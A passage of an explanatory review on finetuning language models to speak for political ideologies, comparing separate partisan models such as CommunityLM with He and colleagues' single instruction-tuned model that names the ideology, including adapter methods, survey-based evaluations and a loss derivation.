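# Instruction tuning one language model to speak for several political ideologies

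## Background: how a language model is given a political point of view

A researcher who wants to know how American liberals and conservatives would each react to an event, such as a court ruling on abortion, can run a survey or read what both groups post online. It is quicker to have a language model write both reactions. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If a political question doesn't specify a viewpoint, the model gives one answer, often a cautious one. The researcher needs two answers, each resembling what people on that side would write.

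There are two main ways to train a language model to express political points of view. One is to train two copies of the model, each on one side's writing, as *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) did with tweets. The other is to train a single copy on both sides' writing, with a label such as "liberal" or "conservative" attached to every example, so that a user can later choose the voice by including the label in the request. *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposed this single labelled model as the more flexible and less resource-intensive choice. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of what training does and doesn't change in a model.

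### Prediction, finetuning and instructions

Every method here relies on next-word prediction. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After the words "The minimum wage should be", the model gives some probability to "raised" and some to "abolished". As far as anyone can tell from the output, a political viewpoint is a tendency to give some continuations like these more probability than others. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, billions of values produced by its long initial training run.

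Finetuning resumes that training on a smaller, chosen body of text. For a model with weights $\Phi$, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training set $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of pairs of a context $x$ and a text $y$ that should follow it. The token at position $t$ in $y$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in $y$ before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token $y_t$ more probable, given $x$ and $y_{<t}$. If the examples are tweets by conservatives, and conservatives write "abolished" more often than other people do, the model becomes more likely to write "abolished" too.

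Instruction tuning uses the same calculation but arranges the data so that $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is the desired response. A model trained only to continue text might follow the line "Give a conservative view of school closures" with four more essay questions, while an instruction-tuned model writes the view. He and colleagues describe the technique as a bridge between next-word prediction and what the user intends.

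AI companies use large-scale instruction tuning to turn a raw "base" model into a chat assistant. They usually combine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Political instruction tuning is a second, much smaller round, with instructions that name a political side. He and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already tuned for conversation.

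A prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. Many systems split it into the user's message and a system prompt, which holds standing directions from whoever runs the service. A system prompt can assign a viewpoint without any training. *Political Plasticity* (2026) does this with one-line directions to behave as a person with a left or a right ideology, changing only that one word between its two conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a system prompt that casts the model as a Swiss policy adviser, names the adviser's party and sets the language of the reply. A prompt can also include a few sample answers for the model to imitate, which is known as few-shot prompting.

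None of this changes the model's weights, so it takes little compute, but it is sometimes too weak. When Stammbach and colleagues gave 2024 chatbots only a party's name, the answers for different parties were strikingly similar, which is why the researchers went on to train a model.

The approaches differ in whether the weights or the context determine the ideology. Separate partisan models encode it in the weights, so a conservative answer comes from $P_{\Phi_{\text{con}}}(y \mid \text{topic})$ and a liberal answer requires another set of weights, $\Phi_{\text{lib}}$. A single labelled model has one set of weights, $\Phi$, and takes the ideology from the context, as in $P_{\Phi}(y \mid \text{conservative}, \text{topic})$. Prompting without training also puts the ideology in the context, but $\Phi$ is still the original model's weights, which have not been trained for the task.

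### Adapters: LoRA and QLoRA

Full finetuning can change every weight, so each tuned version is a complete model. A tuned version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred would take up about 35 terabytes. Hu and colleagues devised low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid storing a complete model for each version.

Most of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices, that multiply the signal passing through them. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction next to it:

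$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input and $h$ is the output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A matrix in GPT-3 can be 12,288 by 12,288, which is about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the tuned model behaves exactly like the original at the first step of training.

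Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is based on the assumption that adapting a model takes only a few independent directions of change. This held on the tasks Hu and colleagues tried with GPT-3, such as turning questions into database queries and summarising chats, where a rank $r$ of one or two was enough. They did not tune a model to express a political point of view.

The trained pair of matrices is the adapter. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices, which cut the file for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the shared original. To switch versions, the operator subtracts one correction from the weights and adds another. Once a correction has been added to the weights, a busy service can't easily process requests for different versions in the same batch. Keeping the corrections separate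 solves this but makes the model somewhat slower.

LoRA still has to hold the whole frozen model in memory during training. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory this takes by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Four bits allow only sixteen distinct values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the method spaces these values more closely where weights are most concentrated. It also divides the weights into blocks, gives each block its own scaling constant, and then compresses the constants. For each calculation, the software expands the weights back to 16 bits. The training signal passes through them but changes only the adapter.

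This cut the memory needed to finetune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one professional graphics processor. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with ordinary 16-bit finetuning, provided that every layer had an adapter. They also report that a model with 7 billion weights, the size that He and colleagues used, takes up about 5 gigabytes when compressed, and an adapter of common size takes up 26 megabytes.

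### Speaking for a side, leaning to a side, staying neutral

People who set out to adjust a model's politics may be after quite different things, and the vocabulary doesn't help to keep them apart.

The researcher with the court ruling wants a model that can speak for any side the user names. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this steerable pluralism and requires the model to reflect the chosen perspective faithfully. Faithfulness matters because a model that produces a caricature of a conservative on request is easy to steer but useless for research.

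A model finetuned to lean one way whatever the question differs from a single model that can speak for several ideologies. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) finetunes a version of GPT-3.5 into two such partisan models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. The right-wing model learned from 6.8 million tokens of text, including magazines such as *National Review* and books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. *PoliTune* (2024) does something similar with instruction data, building one left-leaning set and one right-leaning set. The instruction format doesn't by itself make a model steerable, because a model tuned only on one side's responses will lean that way. To give the user a choice, the training data must include responses from both sides, with labels. Researchers can also use two separate partisan models side by side in place of one steerable model.

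The maker of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT also built DepolarizingGPT, a model meant to be neutral and to integrate both perspectives. Chatbot companies seem to aim for neutrality too. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that all three gave more neutral answers after tuning: from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from none to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Developers' efforts at neutrality may explain the rise, although *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) traces a consistent partisan lean to the same stage of training.

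Neutrality can mean refusing to answer or setting out every reasonable position, which the *Roadmap* calls Overton pluralism. The second kind can be built from a steerable model. Stammbach and colleagues generate an answer for each Swiss party and have another model summarise the answers. Making a neutral model steerable is harder. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) wanted simulated Flemish parties to bargain over a coalition. They argue that RLHF leaves standard models too neutral and agreeable to hold a partisan line, so they trained the simulated parties to be partisan.

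### What "ideology" means, and who wants it

In most of these studies, ideology is a single American axis that runs from liberal to conservative. He and colleagues use "liberal", "left" and "Democratic" as synonyms in their instructions, though political theorists distinguish between them. The researchers also inferred the politics of the people who wrote the training text instead of asking them. Jiang and colleagues based this on the politicians each user followed on Twitter. He and colleagues trained on the same tweets, and for much of the real-world data they tested against, they inferred ideology from the political leaning of the websites that users linked to.

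Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, relied on the rules of Reddit forums such as AskALiberal and AskConservatives, where only members of the named group are supposed to answer, and excluded users who had commented in both. They warn that "Americans" in their system means Americans who post on one particular forum. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" have the same limitation. A label inferred from online behaviour picks out people who are politically active online, who may not write or think much like quieter voters in the same party.

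Political labels are more reliable when the text comes from parliamentary candidates or speakers whose party is known. Stammbach and colleagues use about 100,000 comments by Swiss candidates. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) uses speeches from the UK Parliament, each labelled with the speaker's party and that party's position from far left to far right.

Social scientists are the most obvious users of such models. Jiang and colleagues also hoped that ordinary people would use them to explore the other side's worldview, and He and colleagues mention content moderation and targeted messaging. Voting-advice services are another possible use. The Swiss comments come from smartvote, a site that matches voters to candidates who gave similar answers to a questionnaire. About one in five Swiss voters consults it before an election. General chatbots have given poor voting advice.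 Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using them after popular chatbots recommended two of fifteen parties far too often.

Political campaigns may be the most eager buyers of simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists already simulate voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war, using tools that include pools of AI agents standing in for an electorate. In *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* (Pazzanese, 2026), consultants from both parties say they expect pollsters to test messages on "synthetic" cohorts, particularly for voters who are hard to reach by phone.

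Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab is warier. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli said that language models imitate average behaviour well but outliers poorly, and that outliers matter in politics because they sway other people. Novelli would allow simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for a decision like whether to enter an alliance.

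### From two models to one, and the claim about cost

Jiang and colleagues built their Republican and Democratic models in 2022 from GPT-2, which was small even then. In September 2023, Haller and colleagues presented OpinionGPT, which shows answers from eleven groups side by side, including liberals and conservatives. They first used one model with a different prompt for each group, then switched to one adapter per group because the voices overlapped less. The single labelled model by He and colleagues came out that November. Researchers have since used both designs. Stammbach and colleagues in 2024 and Koniaris and colleagues in 2025 put the party in the input, so that one tuned model can serve all parties. In 2026, Van Mulders and colleagues gave each Flemish party its own adapter and swapped the adapters in and out of one shared model, turn by turn, on consumer hardware. In *The Amplifying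 Mirror* (2026), Tam located a partisan direction in the internal activity of a Llama model and shifted the output by strengthening or removing that direction as the model generated text, without changing the weights.

In arguing for a single model, He and colleagues say that separate liberal and conservative models would double the resources required and complicate deployment, whereas one model adapts to whichever ideology the instruction names. Two full copies of a model would take twice the storage, but He and colleagues used QLoRA, which trains a small adapter added to the model, in this case Llama 2. On Dettmers and colleagues' figures, a second adapter would have taken up about 26 megabytes next to a 5-gigabyte model, an increase of about half a percent.

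If one model is the better choice, then, the main reason must be training time, the convenience of switching sides by changing a word, or the quality of the answers, rather than storage. Training one model on both camps' arguments about the same ruling could improve the answers if it learns the subject once and the disagreement from the labels, or worsen them if it blends the two voices. Haller and colleagues saw less blending once each group had its own adapter, but they judged this by reading the outputs and had moved to a larger model at the same time.

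## Training a separate model for each side

CommunityLM, which He and colleagues set out to improve on in 2023, uses separate models for Democrats and Republicans throughout. Jiang and colleagues had both models finish the same sentences and compared the results with a national survey. They also trained a single model on everyone's tweets, and it failed badly. This is the main early evidence for keeping the sides separate, though it is less clear what it implies for a single model trained on labeled text.

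### How CommunityLM works

Jiang and colleagues started with about 1.07 million active American Twitter accounts and a list of 930 politicians' accounts. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six of the Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two of the Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They required more follows for Democrats because Democrats outnumbered Republicans on Twitter by about 2.65 to 1. This gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans.

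About three quarters of the accounts met neither rule and were excluded, such as that of a Republican who followed a single Democratic senator. The rules select committed partisans, as the researchers intended. However, the lists of who followed whom date from February 2022, while the tweets run from January 2019 to 10 April 2020. Anyone who switched sides in between has old tweets labelled with the new party.

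The tweets stop on the day the survey began, so the models could not learn from later events. After discarding very short tweets, the researchers had 7.6 million from Democrats and 4.8 million from Republicans. They then removed Democratic tweets at random until each side had 4,759,441, so that neither model would benefit from more text.

They then finetuned two copies of GPT-2, each with 124 million weights, one on each party's tweets. Each copy made ten passes through its tweets on an ordinary gaming graphics card. For comparison, they trained two models of the same size from scratch on tweets alone.

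To find a party's attitude to a person or group X, they gave that party's model a prompt such as "X is the" and generated 1,000 continuations. They kept the first line of each. A separate program, trained to judge the sentiment of tweets, scored each line as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The party's stance is the average:

$$s_c(X) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \text{sentiment}(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim P_{\Phi_c}(\,\cdot \mid \text{“}X\text{ is the”})$$

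Here $c$ is the party, $\Phi_c$ denotes the weights of its model and $y_i$ is one continuation. If $s_{\text{Dem}}(X)$ is higher than $s_{\text{Rep}}(X)$, the method predicts that Democrats like X more than Republicans do. The prompt does not mention a party.

Comparing the models' next-word probabilities shows their differences more directly. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, followed by "joke" and then "hero", at 2.1%.

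### The survey test

The American National Election Studies surveyed 3,080 adults in April 2020 and had them rate 16 people and 14 groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The models are tested on predicting which party's respondents rated each of the 30 higher on average. Democrats rated 21 of them higher, so a program that always answers "Democrats" scores 70%.

Jiang and colleagues compared their models with a simple search that finds all tweets containing a surname or keyword and averages their sentiment by party. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and the larger GPT-3 Curie without tuning, starting the prompt with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". The table gives the scores for the worst and best of four prompt wordings.

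| Method | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2, party named in the prompt | 72.00% | 77.33% |
| Untuned GPT-3 Curie, party named in the prompt | 83.33% | 93.33% |
| Surname search, no language model | – | 93.33% |
| Two GPT-2 models trained from scratch | 86.00% | 90.67% |
| Two finetuned GPT-2 models | 84.67% | 97.33% |
| One GPT-2 finetuned on both sides' tweets, party named in the prompt | 38.00% | 53.33% |

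The two finetuned models scored highest, but by a small margin. The test has 30 items, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The models' best score, 97.33%, is an average over five runs and works out at one mistake in four of the runs and none in the fifth. The surname search made two mistakes, on "illegal immigrants" and "big business". When the researchers replaced their sentiment program with an older one that relies on a word list, the finetuned models' best score fell to 93.33%, the same as the search's.

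Most of the items are also easy. For example, Democrats gave Donald Trump an average rating of 18 and Republicans gave him 78, so even a crude method should get the order right. The models tend to make mistakes where the parties nearly agree. The finetuned models got the order wrong for "White people" (a gap of 5.9 points), and Curie got it wrong for "Asian people" (5.5) and Anthony Fauci (8.4).

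Training seems to help with names that rarely come up. The phrase "Hispanic people" appears in only 28 of the Democratic tweets and 21 of the Republican ones, yet it isn't among the errors that Jiang and colleagues list for the finetuned models. Keyword search depends on someone choosing good keywords, and its score dropped to 86.67% when the researchers used full names instead of surnames. The language models had already learned that "Biden" and "Joe Biden" are the same person.

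The finetuned models' scores depended on the wording of the prompt, though. With only the name as a prompt, they scored 84.67%, partly because many continuations were like "X???", which is normal in a tweet but reveals little about anyone's opinion. Adding "is" or "are" raised the score to 96.00%, "is a" gave 91.33% and "is the" gave 97.33%. Nobody could have known in advance that "is the" would score highest, and the researchers learned this from the same 30 items on which they report the score. The same is true of Curie's best wording, which scored 93.33%, while the other three scored 83.33%.

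Another concern is that the models copy their training data. Jiang and colleagues found that 65% of the tweets the Republican model generated from the "is the" prompt were already in the training data, as were 70% of the Democratic model's. They recommend fewer passes through the data and avoiding greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. It's unclear how much greedy decoding contributed, because one part of their paper specifies it but another describes random sampling, and greedy decoding would have produced the same continuation a thousand times. Either way, a model that mostly repeats old tweets works much like a search, which may be why the search did nearly as well.

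Copying doesn't ruin the averages, since the copied tweets are real opinions from the correct party. It is a bigger problem when predicting how each side would react to something new, such as next month's court ruling. The survey can't test such predictions, because all 30 names already appeared in the tweets.

The models also reproduce the peculiarities of Twitter. Both rated Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic primaries, very highly, although Republicans in the survey gave him 29 out of 100. A simple search of the tweets ranks Yang first among 16 public figures for Democrats and third for Republicans, so the enthusiasm was already in the data before training.

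### What happened when the sides shared a model

The last row of the table comes from an appendix experiment in which Jiang and colleagues finetuned one GPT-2 on both sets of tweets, nine and a half million in total, and named the party only in the prompt ("As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think"). Depending on the prompt's wording, the model scored 53.33%, 50.67%, 52.67% or 38.00%. A GPT-2 trained from scratch on the same tweets did no better, scoring 47.33% to 55.33%. All of these scores are below the 70% that comes from always answering "Democrats". They are also below the 72% to 77% that GPT-2 scored before any finetuning, so finetuning on the combined tweets made it worse at telling the parties apart.

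The researchers conjecture that the combined tweets "neutralizes the sentiment" the model was supposed to learn. A model trained on equal amounts of both sides' text learns roughly the average of the two:

$$P_{\text{pooled}}(y \mid x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{Dem}}(y \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{Rep}}(y \mid x)$$

If the opening words don't shift the model away from this average, the "Democrat" and "Republican" answers come from the same mixture, and any difference between them is due to chance. The score should then be around 50%, which fits seven of the eight results but doesn't explain the 38%, which is worse than guessing.

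Finetuning may instead have left the opinions in the model but stopped the phrase "As a Republican, I think" from bringing them out. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. Before finetuning, GPT-2 had learned something about what tends to follow that phrase, as its score of up to 77% shows. The tweets had no such openings, so ten passes through them did nothing to reinforce that knowledge and could easily have erased it.

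Both explanations point to the missing labels. Jiang and colleagues don't report training a model on tweets that were all labelled with their authors' parties, which is the test that matters for the single labelled model. With labels, the model can learn $P(y \mid \text{Republican}, x)$ directly instead of averaging. The control shows that naming a party in the prompt doesn't make up for leaving it out of the training data, at least for a model as small as GPT-2.

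More recent work comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, derived from surveys, about which answers people prefer. One model received feedback from a group that was 90% Democrats, and the other from a group that was 90% Republicans. The researchers then replaced some or all of each group's feedback with feedback from the general population. In a small Qwen model, the pair gave different answers to 31.9% of new questions when their feedback was fully separate, 21.3% when a quarter of it was shared, and 3.8% when all of it was. The last figure is unsurprising because both models were then learning from the same people, but the steady decline shows how quickly mixing reduces the difference. Each figure comes from a single run.

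They also trained single models on a balanced mixture in which every example named the user's party, and the results depended heavily on the model. Mistral-7B changed its answer on 19–24% of questions when the prompt described the user as a Republican instead of a Democrat, whereas two separately trained copies had differed on only 12.1%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the labels changed only 3–4% of the single model's answers, whereas the separate copies had differed on 40.9% of questions. This test was exploratory, with one run per model, and the label described the person asking, which isn't quite the same as instructing the model to speak for a side. Still, the results suggest that labels can prevent the cancelling-out in some models and barely help in others.

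### More communities than two

When each group has its own model, adding a group means training another model, and the groups don't have to fit on a common scale. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained models on the online news, television and radio that people consume instead of on what people write. The models' answers predicted survey responses about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, most accurately for people who follow the media closely. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes CommunityLM-style models for individual states, cities or congressional districts, although a single district would supply far fewer tweets than a national party.

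He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, object to the division into two camps. They grouped 135,000 Twitter users by the news outlets they shared and kept the 20 largest communities. Few were uniformly liberal or conservative. Even in the most conservative, whose members mostly shared Fox News and Breitbart, 5% of tweets were liberal, and several others were close to an even split. The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model for each community. During training, each model periodically received a fresh set of tweets, drawn partly from other communities in proportion to how often members of the model's own community retweeted them. This pools some data across communities but keeps each community's balance of liberal and conservative tweets the same.

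The researchers report a closer match with the survey than earlier methods achieved. However, these communities were never surveyed. To get a target for a community that is 30% liberal, the researchers combined 30% of the liberals' average rating with 70% of the conservatives'. A model can score well by reproducing that blend, so the test can't confirm that a community's views differ from it.

### From raw tweets to written answers

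A model finetuned on tweets writes tweets and can't reliably answer a questionnaire or explain a position. Later projects dealt with this by turning each side's posts into instructions and responses.

*PoliTune* trained separate right-wing and left-wing versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The right-wing text came from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-wing text from Democratic forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, graded every post from 0 to 3 for how clearly it expressed the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced about 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples. Training on them moved the models in the intended directions on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Training on the raw posts worked less well.

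The posts were still messy, and so were the models trained on them. A left-wing Mistral described itself as a libertarian who believes in the rule of law, then broke off with the words "can't afford it". *PoliTune* therefore also had Llama-3-70B write two new answers to each instruction, one in line with the target ideology and one against it. It trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

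$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{\Phi}(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_{\Phi_0}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_{\Phi}(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_{\Phi_0}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The instruction is $x$, the preferred answer is $y^{+}$ and the rejected one is $y^{-}$. $\Phi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were under $\Phi_0$. About 2,800 right-wing and 2,300 left-wing pairs were enough, using LoRA adapters and a single graphics processor.

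Separate models are particularly useful here because the right-wing model should prefer answers that the left-wing model should reject. Without labels, a shared model would be trained on contradictory preferences about the same question, which would make the cancelling-out problem worse.

The tidier answers have the drawback that no conservative wrote them. In one right-wing example, the preferred answer to a question about checking sources recommends the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. That reads like an outsider's idea of a conservative, and a model trained on it will learn that idea.

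The evidence that the method works is also thin. GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right) on five prompts, two of which are identical. The other measure is the Political Compass. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that finetuning changes a model's score on this test, but the political content of the training data makes no particular difference. That study covered only a few models. *PoliTune*'s left- and right-wing versions did move in opposite directions, which finetuning in general wouldn't explain. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* likewise reports that RightWingGPT moved to the right on all four orientation tests it was given.

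He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, stayed closer to what people had written. They collected four years of posts from five political forums on Reddit (r/Liberal, r/NeutralPolitics, r/Anarcho_Capitalism, r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald) and used software to sort them into topics. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 posts from every forum that discussed it. They told it to write questions that would divide the forums, along with each forum's answer, using only the posts and no prior knowledge of the forums. For example, on taxing legal marijuana, the answer for r/Liberal is that the money should go to public services and health, while the answer for r/Conservative is that high taxes strengthen the black market.

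Generating the political data cost about $2 in OpenAI fees. Each forum had between 234 and 303 instructions, and finetuning a Llama-3.1-8B adapter on them took about 30 seconds.

The researchers tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions. Averaged across the five forums, the finetuned Llama models chose the expected answer 60.2% of the time, while an untuned Llama given the forum's name in the prompt did so 61.6% of the time. With GPT-3.5, finetuning did better than prompting overall, at 58.8% to 51.2%, but slightly worse on topics absent from the training data, at 62.6% to 64.2%. Separate training therefore added little for famous forums like these. It is more clearly useful for communities with no name to put in a prompt, such as a cluster of people who share the same news sites.

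Even these scores depend on GPT-4o, which wrote both the "expected" answers and the training data. When human annotators read the forums and answered 20 of the questions, their answers matched GPT-4o's on 75% for r/Liberal but only 55% for r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald. The researchers had also tried posting the questions on the forums, but moderators deleted the posts and some forums banned the researchers' accounts.

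This method separates the forums only when it trains the models. Before that, GPT-4o compares all the forums to find the questions that divide them. The resulting data pairs each question with several answers, each tagged with its forum, and would work equally well for training a single labelled model. Several of the same researchers had proposed that design a year earlier, but here they trained one model per forum.

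### Partisan models as fixed reference points

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) instead used a liberal and a conservative model as the two ends of a scale for measuring the political slant of ordinary chatbots.

They wrote 105 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion and guns, and collected 105 responses to each from six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of both. To analyse the responses they used item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that allows some questions to be more revealing than others. In its standard form, the probability that a model declines to answer statement $i$ is

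$$P_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's overall tendency to decline, $\beta_i$ is how high that tendency must be before declining becomes more likely than not, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. A second calculation takes only the responses that did express a view and places each model between left and right.

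The partisan versions make the first calculation possible because it requires both models that answer and models that don't. ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for its left-wing version and 1.66% for its right-wing version. Llama's rate fell from 55.02% to 3.54% in the left-wing version and 12.56% in the right-wing version. When the untuned models did take a position, it fell between those of their partisan versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated chatbots' political bias by forcing them to choose an answer.

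The conclusion is only as reliable as the partisan models used as reference points. If the right-wing model were further to the right, every chatbot would look more liberal by comparison. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a shared set of well-tested partisan models. They checked their own models partly by rating the answers themselves, knowing which answers to expect.

Giving each side its own weights provides a fixed reference point, because a laboratory can store them and run the same test years later. But the weights in this study may not have contributed much to the slant. The left-wing Llama had only 16 training examples and the right-wing one had 33, and Wachter and colleagues attribute most of the slant to the system prompt, which told each model which values to reflect. None of their six models combined a partisan prompt with the original weights, so it's impossible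 to tell how much the training added.

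## Training one model on instructions that name the ideology

In 2023, He and colleagues trained a single model on the tweets that Jiang and colleagues had collected for CommunityLM, about 4.76 million from each side. A GPT-2 finetuned on the same mixture a year earlier could not distinguish between the parties. For the 2023 model, they paired each tweet with an instruction that named its author's side.

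### The recipe

He and colleagues first ran a named entity recogniser over the tweets to find out what each one mentions. This program picks out the names of people, places, organisations and similar things. They discarded names of fewer than two letters and names that occurred fewer than 100 times. The most frequent remaining names were "Trump", "God", "America", "Democrats" and "American".

The second step turns each tweet into a training pair. The instruction is "Generate a [label] perspective towards [entity]" and the desired response is the tweet. The label is chosen at random from "liberal", "left" and "Democratic" for a liberal's tweet, and from "conservative", "right" and "Conservative" for a conservative's. The entity is a name from the tweet, picked at random if there are several. If there are none, the instruction ends after "perspective".

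If a liberal account posted "Congress just sold us out again", that tweet could become the response to the instruction "Generate a left perspective towards Congress". If the same account posted "so tired of this", the instruction might be "Generate a Democratic perspective".

He and colleagues then finetuned Llama-2-7b-chat with QLoRA, cutting each input off at a length of 48. They made three passes through the data. Each update used a batch of 2,200 examples, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was $2 \times 10^{-4}$. If they used every tweet, they made about 13,000 updates. Training took 90 hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

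To get a side's view of an issue, they gave the finished model the same instruction with the issue, such as "COVID-19 mask mandates", in the entity slot. They generated 1,000 responses per issue for each side and studied the proportions, much as Jiang and colleagues had done with their two models.

### What the label changes in training

Training minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should have written. With and without the ideology label, the losses are

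$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} = -\sum_{(c,x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\Phi(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}} = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the label, $x$ is the rest of the instruction and $y$ is the tweet. The only difference is whether the model gets to see $c$ before it predicts the tweet.

Now take one context $x$, such as a particular policy, and suppose that each side contributes half of the tweets about it. Call the two sides' distributions of tweets $P_L$ and $P_C$. Without labels, the average loss per tweet is

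$$-\tfrac12\sum_y P_L(y)\log P_\Phi(y)-\tfrac12\sum_y P_C(y)\log P_\Phi(y) = -\sum_y M(y)\log P_\Phi(y)$$

with $M = \tfrac12 P_L + \tfrac12 P_C$. The right-hand side equals $H(M) + D_{KL}(M\,\|\,P_\Phi)$. The first term, the entropy of $M$, measures how unpredictable the tweets are, and no amount of training changes it. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are identical. The best an unlabelled model can do is therefore to match $M$, the average of the two sides. With labels, the sum splits into one problem for each value of $c$, and the best solutions are $P_L$ and $P_C$ themselves.

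If 80% of one side's tweets and 10% of the other's approve of a policy, balanced training without ideology labels pushes the model towards 45% approval for both sides. Training with labels pushes it towards 80% for the first side and 10% for the second.

The 45% model writes an approving tweet 45% of the time and a disapproving one 55% of the time. This split doesn't make its tweets moderate, since each can be as heated as anything in the data. Once the first few words show which side a tweet takes, the rest will tend to follow that side.

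Two datasets of equal size can still differ in how much they cover each topic. Jiang and colleagues balanced their two sets of tweets exactly, yet the phrase "illegal immigrants" appears in 2,233 Republican tweets and only 251 Democratic ones. With a nine-to-one split like this, the unlabelled target in the example would be 17% or 73%, depending on which side wrote most of the tweets, while the labelled targets would still be 80% and 10%.

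This is probably why the pooled GPT-2 failed in 2022, but Jiang and colleagues report no labelled version to compare it with.

The mathematics gives the best possible result, and real training can fall short of it. In the example, knowing the label reduces the loss by 0.40 bits per tweet if approval is all the model has to predict. Over a whole tweet, a label with two equally common values can reduce the loss by at most one bit. A tweet of 30 tokens at three bits each has a total loss of 90 bits, so ignoring the label would raise the loss by at most about 1%. A small model could mostly learn spelling, slang and hashtags and make little use of the label. If the two sides write alike on some subject, the label doesn't reduce the loss there at all.

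### A comparison using years instead of parties

The untuned Llama was the only model that He and colleagues compared with theirs. To see what the label adds, they would also have needed a model trained on the same tweets without labels, and a separate model for each ideology. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) made that three-way comparison with years instead of ideologies.

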